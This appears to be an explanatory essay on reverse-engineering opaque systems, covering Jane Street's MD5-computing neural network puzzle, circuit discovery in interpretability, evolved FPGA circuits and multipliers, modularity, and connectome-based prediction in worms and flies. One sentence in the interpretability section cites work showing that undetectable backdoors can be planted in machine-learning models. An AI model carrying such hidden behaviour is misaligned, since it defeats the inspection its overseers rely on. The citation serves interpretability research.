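If the DLIN assumption turned out to be false, the best proof that someone can hide a circuit's design would fail, but this would not give anyone a way to read circuits. Obfuscation would also exist if P equalled NP, because a fast program could then reduce every circuit to a standard form shared by all equivalent circuits. This would hide the original design but make functions far easier to read.

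### A network that computes a hash function

Jane Street, the firm behind the Star Battle chip, also published a complete neural network, including its weights, and challenged people to work out what it did. The network output 0 for almost every short text, including the sample input "vegetable dog". Its designer built it so that nobody could use gradients to work backwards from a nonzero output to an input.

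A university student named Alex began with the weights, which were all whole numbers. Training would hardly ever produce that, so somebody had built the network by hand. Its last two layers were easy to read. They take 16 bytes, and compare each byte v with a stored number x by computing

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

For whole numbers, this is 1 if v = x and 0 otherwise. The final unit adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it gives 1 only if every byte matches. Alex could read the 16 stored numbers from the weight file, but he didn't know how the other roughly 2,500 layers turned a text into 16 bytes.

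He traced connections for hours but found no part that he could name. He then rewrote the network as a set of equations and inequalities, with an extra whole-number variable for each ReLU, and used a solver to search for an input that made the network output 1, but the solver did not finish.

In around 1,500 layers of the network, 80% of the units only passed on a value. Alex merged these with the units they copied, combined units with identical inputs, and dropped each ReLU that could never receive a negative number. This reduced the problem from about 2 million units to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

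Next he calculated the range of values that each unit could take. Many ranges were as narrow as 0 to 1, so he could restate the problem for a SAT solver, with 200,000 variables. After a day the solver had reduced these to 20,000, but it got no further, although the same approach had worked on the Star Battle chip.

Alex then considered the puzzle's designer, who seemed to have chosen a function that search could not reverse, even though the puzzle presumably had a solution. Hash functions, which turn a text into a short code of fixed length, are a standard example. Cryptographers design them so that nobody can work back from the code to the text.

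The widths of the layers also followed a pattern that repeated exactly 32 times, and Alex read in a ChatGPT response that most common hash functions work in 32 blocks. This was a loose clue because the standard description of MD5, a widely used hash function from the 1990s, has 64 steps. Alex ran some texts through the network and through separate programs for several hash functions. The values in the second-to-last layer matched MD5 and none of the others.

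MD5 repeatedly adds numbers, so the designer built an adder about 20 layers deep that works out carries in parallel, as the Pentium's circuit for multiplying by three does. Jane Street reports that some other solvers recognised this adder.

### The bug that nobody intended

Alex noticed that the network gave the wrong hash for texts longer than about 32 characters. Hoping the error was a deliberate way in, he spent two days tracing its cause. He had Google's Gemini write an ordinary MD5 program, then searched the network's 32 blocks for units whose values tracked the program's variables. Labelling these units let him find where the network departed from MD5 on long texts.

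The fault was in the first seven layers, which record the length of the text in bits. They should spread the length over several bytes, each holding at most 255. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, so the first byte should be 128 and the second should be 1, which is worth 256. The network instead puts 384 in the first byte. Later layers, meant to split this number into eight bits, produce seven ones and a lowest "bit" of 130. That value then passes through the rest of the network, which the designer had built for zeros and ones.

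The bug did not help Alex reverse the hash, and Jane Street told him it was an accident. Hints in the puzzle had already pointed to two lowercase English words separated by a space. A list of the 10,000 most popular words had failed, but a longer one gave the answer.

chrislernunes (2026), in *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network*, gives it as "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. Using only the last two of 2,721 linear layers, chrislernunes found it in about 1.2 seconds. But that search began with phrases from Sutton's essay, so the answer was probably no longer a secret. The write-up also prints two versions of the hash that differ in one digit, which makes the network's output of 1 for "bitter lesson" the better confirmation.

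| Finding | How solvers reached it |
|---|---|
| Somebody built the network by hand | Read from the whole-number weights |
| The output is 1 only if 16 bytes match stored ones | Read from the last two layers |
| The computation has 32 repeated blocks | Read from the layer widths |
| The blocks compute a hash function | Guessed from what a puzzle designer might choose |
| The hash function is MD5 | Confirmed by running sample texts |
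| Long texts give wrong hashes | Noticed by running the network, then traced through its units |
| The answer is two English words | Guessed from the designer's hints, then confirmed by running the network |

The key step was the guess about hash functions, which came from knowing how people design puzzles. Alex never proved that the network always computes MD5, and it doesn't for long texts, so someone who had tested only short texts would have wrongly concluded that it always does.

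Even with the right description, nobody can list all the texts the network accepts. There are more than 2<sup>75</sup> times as many texts of 31 printable characters as there are MD5 codes, so some of these texts almost certainly have the same code as "bitter lesson", but no practical way to find one is publicly known.

### Finding the part of a trained network that matters

Nobody chose the weights of a trained network, so a reader can't ask what the designer would have chosen. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often look for a "circuit", meaning a small subset of the network's units and connections that reproduces some behaviour by itself, rather than a circuit of gates. A network with m units has 2<sup>m</sup> subsets of units, far too many to try.

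In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether a more efficient search could find circuits. They defined many versions of the problem for networks made of simple layers. In one version, the goal is to find the smallest subset of the network's components that gives the same output as the full network on a particular input. In another, the subset must match the full network on every input. Many versions are intractable, so no method can solve all cases quickly unless P equals NP. Many remain intractable even when some feature of the network or circuit is small, such as the number of layers. Accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help either.

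The earlier paper *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) found a similar gap between simple and layered models. Finding the smallest set of input values that determines the output is quick for a single unit, but doing so for a network with several layers is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

Adolfi and colleagues also found easier versions of the problem. One is to find a circuit with at least one unit that it can't do without. Suppose a program removes units in a fixed order. The full network reproduces the behaviour and an empty one does not, so at some point removing a single unit must break the behaviour. The program can find such a point by testing the network at the midpoint of the order, then at the midpoint of the half that contains a break, and so on, which takes about 20 tests for a million units. However, the resulting circuit may still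 contain many units that contribute nothing.

As with circuit equivalence, the hardness results describe worst cases, and trained networks may be easier to analyse. Researchers are also developing automatic circuit searches with provable guarantees, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). But even a search that always found a smallest circuit might leave rival explanations, because a network can contain several smallest circuits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone can give certain networks hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection would detect.

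## Evolved circuits and the origin of modules

Alex identified MD5 partly by guessing what a puzzle designer would choose. That approach doesn't work on a circuit that nobody designed, such as one produced by an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm makes random changes to a population of candidate circuits, tests each one, and uses the best as parents for the next generation. Because it scores only what a circuit does, the result need not follow the design rules that let a reader treat a chip as a list of gates.

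### A tone detector with no clock

The best-known example is a circuit that tells two tones apart, which Thompson (1996) describes in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved it on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, using a 10 × 10 corner of its 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could compute any Boolean function of two inputs and exchange signals with its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of all 100 cells.

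The input was a square wave, which switches between a low and a high voltage, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output had to stay at 5 V for one frequency and 0 V for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the wave, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every 1,000,000 and 100,000 nanoseconds.

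Thompson began with 50 random strings. His program loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Earlier attempts had only checked whether the output counted as a 0 or a 1, and they failed because small improvements did not raise the score. The program kept the best string unchanged and replaced the other 49 with new strings made by recombining and mutating the better ones.

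The best circuit in the first generation output a constant 5 V. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. Later circuits produced waveforms that Thompson says would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer", but by about generation 4,100 the output was steady and correct. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells could not be held constant without harming the circuit's performance. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit less reliable. In one case, fixing a cell's function severely impaired the circuit although no other cell used the result. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic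 coupling, neither of which appears in a netlist.

The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked over the range of about 10 °C in which it evolved, but began to make errors outside that range. When Thompson loaded the final population into another corner of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

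### What the analysts could and could not explain

In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell published a detailed analysis of the circuit. They first treated every cell as if it were an ordinary gate, which gave them a logic diagram with three parts. Such a diagram is reliable only if the circuit follows certain rules, and this circuit broke two of them. It had loops of gates outside any register, and it had no clock to give voltages time to settle before other parts used them. The chip's wiring enforced another rule, that no two cells drive the same wire.

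Even so, the diagram was useful. An AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever its other input is, and gates like this interrupt every loop in the first two parts of the circuit whenever the circuit's input is high. Those parts settle within 20 nanoseconds. The third part contains a loop that holds the output steady, so the whole circuit is static for almost all of the high half of each wave, which lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz.

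The output changes only after the input falls. A single high pulse is enough to produce the correct output, which appears within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. The circuit somehow responds to the length of the pulse, even though none of its gates was active during it.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and tested it in several ways. Power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They saw no activity when they routed signals from each loop to an outside pin. They also built a small detector on the chip for pulses too short to see from outside, and it found none.

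A simulation never reproduced the circuit's behaviour, even with many different delays and stray capacitances. A copy built from separate chips didn't work either. The first ancestor that had responded to the tones at all had the same logic diagram as its immediate predecessor, which had not responded, so even a perfect list of gates and connections would not have distinguished the two circuits. The mutations between them had made changes such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored.

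The analysts could explain what happens after the pulse. Loops in the first part begin to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and the other two parts turn differences in the oscillation into a steady output. Delays on the wires between the parts are crucial. The unconnected cells that mattered all lie on or next to those wires, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

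They never found out what physically stores the length of the pulse. They ruled out most candidates, including hidden gate activity and heating, and guessed that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges. They could still conclude that the circuit is very unlikely to work for weeks and then drift into a faulty state, because every high half of the wave resets all the gates.

Few people could follow up this work because the manufacturer discontinued the chip and later FPGAs came with secret file formats. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used a newer chip whose format others had reverse engineered. They evolved two simpler circuits without a clock, one of which had to produce pulses at a chosen rate. They also loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency ranged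 from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz. An unclocked circuit may depend on differences of this size, which a clocked design tolerates.

### Multipliers evolved from ideal gates

Other researchers evolved circuits in simulation, using gates with exact truth tables. In *The Genetic Algorithm as a Discovery Engine*, Miller, Kalganova and colleagues let each gate take inputs only from gates to its left, which rules out loops. They ran their program 1,000 times on the 2-bit multiplier and got 992 correct circuits, of which 139 had only seven gates.

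One of the seven-gate circuits uses a single XOR gate, although the ordinary method has two additions. Its description suggests these formulas:

| Output bit | Evolved formula |
|---|---|
| worth 1 | a<sub>0</sub>b<sub>0</sub> |
| worth 2 | a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>0</sub> XOR a<sub>0</sub>b<sub>1</sub> |
| worth 4 | a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> AND NOT a<sub>0</sub>b<sub>0</sub> |
| worth 8 | a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>0</sub> AND a<sub>0</sub>b<sub>1</sub> |

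Here the third bit of the product depends on the lowest bit, which a human designer would not expect to reuse. In the conventional design, it depends on a carry from the second column. The formula works because 3 × 3 is the only case where a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>0</sub>b<sub>0</sub> are both 1, and also the only case where a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> is 1 but the third bit is 0.

The 3-bit multiplier was much harder to evolve. Only 178 of 550 runs succeeded, and 29 of these produced circuits with fewer than the 30 gates of the best conventional design. The smallest had 26 gates after Miller and colleagues removed a redundant one. They couldn't see any repeating modules in it. In *Towards the Automatic Design of More Efficient Digital Circuits*, Vassilev, Job and Miller (2000) started from correct conventional designs instead of random ones. They reached 23 gates for three bits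 and 57 for four.

These counts treat an AND gate with one inverted input as a single gate. Gajda and Sekanina point out in *An Efficient Selection Strategy for Digital Circuit Evolution* that engineers would usually build it from two. If each such gate counts as two, the 4-bit circuit is larger than the conventional one. Gajda and Sekanina evolved smaller circuits from ordinary gates, using a program that accepts any correct circuit as a parent, even if it is larger than the previous one.

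| Multiplier | Conventional | Earlier evolved circuit | Same circuit, inversions counted | Gajda and Sekanina's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 3-bit | 30 | 23 | 25 | 23 |
| 4-bit | 64 | 57 | 67 | 56 |

The evolved two-bit circuit has no real advantage, because the conventional circuit also has seven gates once its redundant gate g8 is removed. The evolved four-bit circuit uses 56 gates, a modest improvement over the conventional circuit's 64.

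These circuits are easy to prove correct, even when their layout is strange. A circuit of ideal gates without loops has a definite truth table, and the evolutionary program checks every row. A 4-bit multiplier has 256 input pairs, so a perfect score proves that it is correct. Studying the tone detector's gates could not prove the same, because its output depends on something its logic diagram leaves out.

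Adding a bit to both numbers makes the table four times longer. *Formal verification of candidate solutions for post-synthesis evolutionary optimization in evolvable hardware* (Vašíček and Sekanina, 2011) describes a method for larger circuits that starts with a correct circuit and uses a SAT solver to check each mutated version. The method handled circuits with thousands of gates, and its versions of benchmark circuits had 37.8% fewer gates on average than those from a conventional design program. Wide multipliers would presumably still be difficult, because multiplication is hard for SAT solvers, and algebraic programs work best when they can find adders, which evolution may not leave intact.

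Evolution sometimes produces modules. Miller and colleagues evolved 1-bit and 2-bit adders, and the best 2-bit adder consisted of two copies of the best 1-bit adder, with the carry of one feeding the other. Anyone who compared the two could work out how to build an adder of any length. Miller and colleagues hoped to learn a similar principle from the multiplier circuits, but Vassilev and Miller acknowledged in *Embedding Landscape Neutrality to Build a Bridge* that nobody had yet inferred reusable modules from the multipliers.

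### Simon's watchmakers

Engineers use modules because a person can't keep every detail of a large system in mind. In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon proposed another reason, which also applies to nature. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch as a single unit, and if the telephone interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora makes stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and then joins ten of those into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the group he is working on.

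Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added. Tempus completes an attempt with probability 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, about 43 in a million. Hora completes a group with probability 0.99<sup>10</sup>, about 90%, but needs 111 groups per watch. The expected number of steps to finish a group of n parts is

(0.99<sup>−n</sup> − 1) / 0.01.

Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to finish a watch. Hora needs 10.6 steps per group, or 1,170 for the whole watch, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon's own rougher calculation gave a ratio of 4,000.

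Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example was a well-insulated building divided into rooms, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Cubicles in the same room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to equalise. An observer can study one room for a short time and ignore the others, and over longer periods needs only each room's average temperature.

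Modules in a digital circuit can affect each other strongly, but the connections between them are narrow. A single carry can change every later bit of a sum, yet the next adder needs only that one bit from the previous one. Narrow connections, like weak ones, let a reader replace everything inside a module with a short description of what passes in and out.

According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, simulated evolution usually finds non-modular solutions because they are far more numerous and often perform slightly better. Even populations that begin with a modular solution soon lose it, since a mutation that connects two modules often improves performance. The watchmaker parable does not explain why evolved circuits so often lack modules, because an evolutionary program modifies complete circuits and so has no unfinished work to lose.

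### Measuring modularity in a graph

To study where modules come from, researchers need a way to measure them. A common one treats the system as a graph of nodes and connections, divides the nodes into groups, and calculates

Q = Σ<sub>s</sub> [ l<sub>s</sub>/L − (d<sub>s</sub>/2L)<sup>2</sup> ].

L is the total number of connections, and l<sub>s</sub> is the number inside group s. Adding up the number of connections at each node in the group gives d<sub>s</sub>. The first term is the share of connections inside the group. The second is the share expected if the connections were random but each node kept the same number of them. A program searches for the division with the highest Q. Q is always 0 when every node is in one group.

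The eight-gate multiplier has eight wires between gates, not counting those from the inputs. The best division puts g2, g3, g5 and g6 in one group and g4, g7 and g8 in another. The first group has four wires inside it and d = 10, and the second has two wires and d = 6, so

Q = 4/8 − (10/16)<sup>2</sup> + 2/8 − (6/16)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.22.

Moving g6 into the second group gives exactly the same Q. This gate produces the carry of the first half adder and is also an input of the second, so the wiring alone doesn't determine where it belongs. Gates g5 and g6 together make up a half adder, but no wire connects them. Groups with high Q are therefore only a rough guide to functional parts. Q also depends on a graph's size and number of connections, so researchers often compare it with values from randomised graphs.

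### Changing goals and costly connections

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed that changing the task can make modules evolve. They evolved circuits of NAND gates with four inputs, and two of their goals were

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w), and (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w).

Circuits that evolved under a single fixed goal were tangled. When the goal alternated every 20 generations, circuits evolved with a separate part for each XOR. These circuits could adapt quickly to each change because only the final step had to differ.

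Not every experiment has shown this effect. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills without Forgetting* notes that it appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other kinds of network. A later group tried a neural-network version of the experiment and did not reproduce the published result, though it had not yet tested the logic-gate version. The group suspected that rapid switching between two goals might produce networks suited to switching between those particular goals, and proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set. It is also unclear how often natural environments change in a way that keeps the subproblems the same.

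*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) kept the goal fixed and instead tested the effect of selecting for shorter connections. It used another of Kashtan and Alon's tasks, in which a network takes eight pixels as input and must report whether both the left four and the right four contain one of certain patterns. In one treatment, selection depended only on the share of correct answers over all 256 inputs. In the other, it also favoured shorter connections, but only a quarter of the time, so performance mattered more. Each treatment had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks per generation.

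| Result | Performance only | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a separate unit that solves each half | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both" became "either" | 65 | 3 |

The networks penalized for their connections performed better despite the extra demand, perhaps because they had fewer connections to adjust. Clune and colleagues also found networks that performed perfectly but were not modular at all, which helps to explain why selecting for performance alone doesn't produce modules. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length also produced modules, but making mutations more likely to remove connections than add them did not.

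In 44% of the runs with a cost, though, the best division did not separate the left inputs from the right. The cost also raised Q on a task with no natural parts, deciding whether any four of the eight pixels are black. Finding modules in a network therefore doesn't show that its task divides the same way.

Another group has since found that a connection cost produces modules in evolved layouts for communication between the parts of a chip. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), simulations produced modules within modules only with a connection cost, even when the task was hierarchical. The evidence is weaker for networks that learn. Clune and colleagues mention an early experiment in which a preference for short connections produced modules during learning, but a later study with other learning algorithms did not find the same.

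### Modules in trained networks

Ordinary training usually includes neither changing goals nor a penalty on connections, so there is no obvious reason to expect modules in a trained network. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) looked for them in image classifiers after removing 90% of the weights. It used a measure called the n-cut instead of Q. For each group of units, the n-cut takes the fraction of the units' total connection strength that lies in connections leaving the group. It then adds up these fractions, so a low value means that the groups are well separated.

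The study compared each trained network with 320 copies in which every layer's weights had been shuffled. The trained network often had better-separated groups than all 320. But five of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs had worse-separated groups than all their copies, and the study describes trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In a follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) found that trained networks are often more clusterable than networks with random starting weights. They also tried to encourage groups through the starting weights and a penalty during training.

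When the researchers repeated their experiments with another measure of modularity, they found no more than chance would produce. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* describes how to define and measure modularity as an open problem. It distinguishes grouping units by how they respond to inputs from grouping them by how they affect the output, and both differ from grouping them by their connections.

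*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* varied the number of connections between modules in a network and measured whether each module specialised in one part of the task. Modules specialised only when there were extremely few connections between them. Even fairly strong modularity in the wiring could have no bearing on function, so a wiring map may be an unreliable guide to what brain regions do.

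The more recent evidence of modules in language models mainly concerns function. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) examined which neurons matter for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Tasks that use the same brain network in people relied on overlapping neurons in the models, while tasks that use different brain networks relied on distinct ones. These groups of neurons could still have many connections between them, so a program that searched only the weights for separate clusters might not find them.

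*Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) links the degree of modularity in language models to how finely divided their training data is. As its title suggests, researchers may be able to detect a kind of knowledge in a model's activations without being able to remove a part of the model that holds it. Training can also push networks towards simpler wiring, for example by forcing most weights to zero.

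### Machine-designed hardware today

Current programs that design digital circuits usually combine evolution with formal checks. In *CircuitsDNA*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2026) evolve multipliers for neural networks, which can often tolerate small arithmetic errors. Each circuit has four settings, each with a different limit on the largest error. In an 8-bit signed multiplier, an error of 128 is 0.78% of the largest product, 16,384.

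Their program starts from a conventional netlist and tries to make it smaller by adding, deleting and rewiring gates. It rejects any candidate that isn't smaller than the best so far. For each remaining candidate, a SAT solver checks a miter, a circuit that outputs 1 when the candidate's answer differs from the exact product by more than the limit for the chosen setting.

If the solver runs out of time, a separate group of processors tests the candidate on every input. At short time limits, fewer than 1% of the 8-bit candidates needed this test, but they made up 81% to 87% of the candidates that passed. The solver usually rejects a wrong circuit quickly but can take a long time to prove that a circuit is correct.

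One of the evolved multipliers takes up 27% less area than an exact one. In simulations of an image classifier at the least accurate setting, the product of its area and power consumption was 56% lower. Its specification limits the error instead of requiring the exact product ab, but the proof is just as strict because it covers every input at every setting, whether or not anyone can explain the arrangement of the gates.

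Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on a designer's code rather than on gates. Language models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests select the best. In 2025 the company reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of its AI chips. The chip's designers confirmed that the new code was correct. This change was easy to read. The company said its synthesis tools had independently found the same saving later in the design process.

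In 2024 a group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton designed radio chips using a neural network to predict how patterns of metal on a chip would respond to high-frequency signals, and a search program to find patterns with the desired response. The designs look almost random, and Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them. The group checked them with electromagnetic simulations, then had chips made and measured them. The measurements apply only to the chips and frequencies tested. Radio chips have no truth table to check, and no equivalence checker can extend the measurements to every signal or every copy.

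## Brains: what a wiring diagram predicts

Neuroscientists have no specification of the brain against which to check their explanations. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a processor, which does have a specification, to see whether the methods would lead to the explanation that engineers already have. They used the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console.

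Jonas and Kording experimented on a simulation built entirely from the chip's structure. A group called Visual6502 had recovered a netlist of 3,510 transistors from photographs of the silicon. Because all the transistors follow the same known rule, the simulation could calculate the voltage on every wire from the netlist, accurately enough to run commercial video games. Jonas and Kording write that their study would have been impossible without the netlist.

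The chip's "behaviours" were three of those games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the experiments covered only the start of each game.

### The Donkey Kong transistors

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording applied this method to a chip by disabling its transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Some of these stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong or Space Invaders, but that doesn't show that they are specialized for that game.

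If disabling a transistor stops one game from starting but not another, it would be wrong to conclude that the transistor is specific to the first game, because the chip's transistors make up general-purpose parts such as full adders. Presumably, only the game that fails uses the affected part while it starts. Jonas and Kording doubt that the result would carry over to other games.

Their other methods also produced results that looked meaningful.

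| Method | Result on the chip | Why it explains little |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types", including transistors that store a bit | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors respond strongly to certain brightnesses | The examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
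| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences between regions | For Pitfall, it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the other registers |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip processes data |

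None of this produced the explanation engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends the contents of registers to an adder. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and activity record, so more data would not have helped.

### What the critics said

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between brains and processors "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and their wiring changes as they learn, whereas a processor runs many programs on fixed hardware. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but argue that many of the ways the two differ should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one kind of part and no randomness, and an experimenter can reach every transistor.

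Still, a method can fail on a simple system and work better on a complicated one. Disabling a transistor usually either crashes the chip or does nothing. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment in which researchers destroyed small groups of neurons in young zebrafish. The fish kept swimming, but differently. After one such operation they swam more often, even though the researchers had thought the destroyed area was important for swimming. Graded changes like these may reveal more than a crash does.

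The research hospital Shirley Ryan AbilityLab notes that Jonas and Kording also didn't try every available method. Benster's main example of an untried method is stimulation. Someone who could set the voltages on a single transistor and watch its output would soon learn its rule. They could do the same with small groups of transistors to identify gates, then with larger groups to identify adders, and use the wiring diagram to fit the pieces together. A later study, *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), interfered with single transistors in the 6502. Over one stretch of 128 half-cycles of the clock, it found that one transistor affected another in only about 300 of some 36,000 pairs.

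The study also left out the methods that chip analysts use, such as comparing groups of gates with a library of known functions. These methods would probably have found the adder. But they work because designers reuse standard parts, and Benster acknowledges that nobody knows whether a brain has a similar hierarchy of modules.

### What a connectome leaves out

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It resembles a netlist but doesn't include a rule for each part. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, 2026) and other researchers list several things that a simulation needs and a connectome lacks.

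- **The sign of each connection.** A synapse can excite the next neuron or inhibit it. Some neurons release both kinds of chemical. Starburst amacrine cells in the retina, for example, release both GABA, which usually inhibits, and acetylcholine, which usually excites.
- **Its strength.** Larger synapses tend to have larger effects, at least in some types of cell, but two synapses that look alike can behave differently, and one of them may even be silent.
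- **The dynamics of each cell.** The number and type of ion channels in a neuron's membrane determine how strongly and how quickly it responds.
- **The brain's current state.** Some chemicals strengthen or weaken whole sets of connections, so the same wiring can work differently at different times.
- **Signals outside synapses.** Neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells with which they have no contact.

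Microscopes can now show many of the molecules in a synapse as well as its shape. Kording and colleagues want to train a model to predict the electrical properties of a synapse or cell from such images. They need many tissue samples with both recorded activity and molecular images, but no standard collection of these exists. They suggest starting with the retina, where the inputs and outputs are well understood, and say that if the approach fails there, the whole research program fails.

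### Signals in a worm

In 1986, White, Southgate, Thomson and Brenner published a map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, the map lacked many connections in the ventral nerve cord, and earlier attempts to complete it had assumed without justification that a few neurons there were typical of the rest.

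Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 live, immobilised worms and recorded calcium levels in the other neurons. Calcium rises when a neuron is active. This gave them data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 showed a reliable response by a strict statistical test.

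They also simulated the network to find out what the anatomy predicts. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome, estimated its sign from gene activity, and made common assumptions about how fast neurons respond. The simulation had to include every route through the network, because a signal can reach a neuron indirectly.

Directly connected pairs of neurons were more likely to respond than pairs with only indirect connections, and pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But many directly connected pairs showed no response. Across all the pairs, the simulation's predictions of response size had an R<sup>2</sup> below zero, meaning they were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair.

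Randi and colleagues then fitted the signs and strengths of the simulation's connections to their measurements, without adding any connections. The predictions improved but remained poor, so wrong signs and strengths could not be the only problem.

Part of the explanation was signalling outside synapses. In worms with a mutation that blocks one major form of it, the measurements agreed somewhat better with the anatomy. A clear example is the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections. The simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to RID. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. These neurons also have receptors for the chemicals RID releases. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside synapses, sometimes in less than a second.

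The measured signals also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. The genetic changes needed for the experiment left the worms sluggish, so signals in healthy worms may differ. Some of the disagreement could come from wrong assumptions in the simulation.

### Motion detection in a fly

The most successful prediction from a connectome concerns the part of a fruit fly's brain that processes vision. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. They built it without recordings of neural activity and trained it to detect motion in video clips. They then compared its neurons with the measurements in 26 earlier studies.

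The connectome, which was assembled from partial maps, determined which neurons were connected and by how many synapses. Because the fly's eye repeats the same pattern hundreds of times, Lappalainen and colleagues copied the mapped pattern across the whole field of view. Gene activity data determined which connections excite and which inhibit. The researchers themselves chose a simple rule for how neurons respond and assumed that all neurons of one type have the same properties.

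That left 734 numbers for training to set: a response time and a resting voltage for each type of neuron, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, training would have had to set more than a million. Training also set the weights of a small extra network that estimated motion from the neurons' activity. This network received only one moment of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself.

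Some neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the ten best of 50 trained models, taken together, predicted it correctly for all 32. They also correctly predicted that two groups of cells, T4 and T5, are the ones that detect the direction of motion.

Lappalainen and colleagues repeated the work with parts of the information missing, to find out which parts mattered.

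| Information in the model | Bright or dim preference | Does a cell prefer one direction? | Which direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full connectome and signs, with training | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full connectome and signs, without training | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Individual connections and signs but no synapse counts, with training | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
| Only which cell types connect, with training | Poor | Poor | Poor |

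The wiring and signs were therefore enough to predict the bright or dim preference even when the other 734 numbers were random. Predicting the direction of motion also required training.

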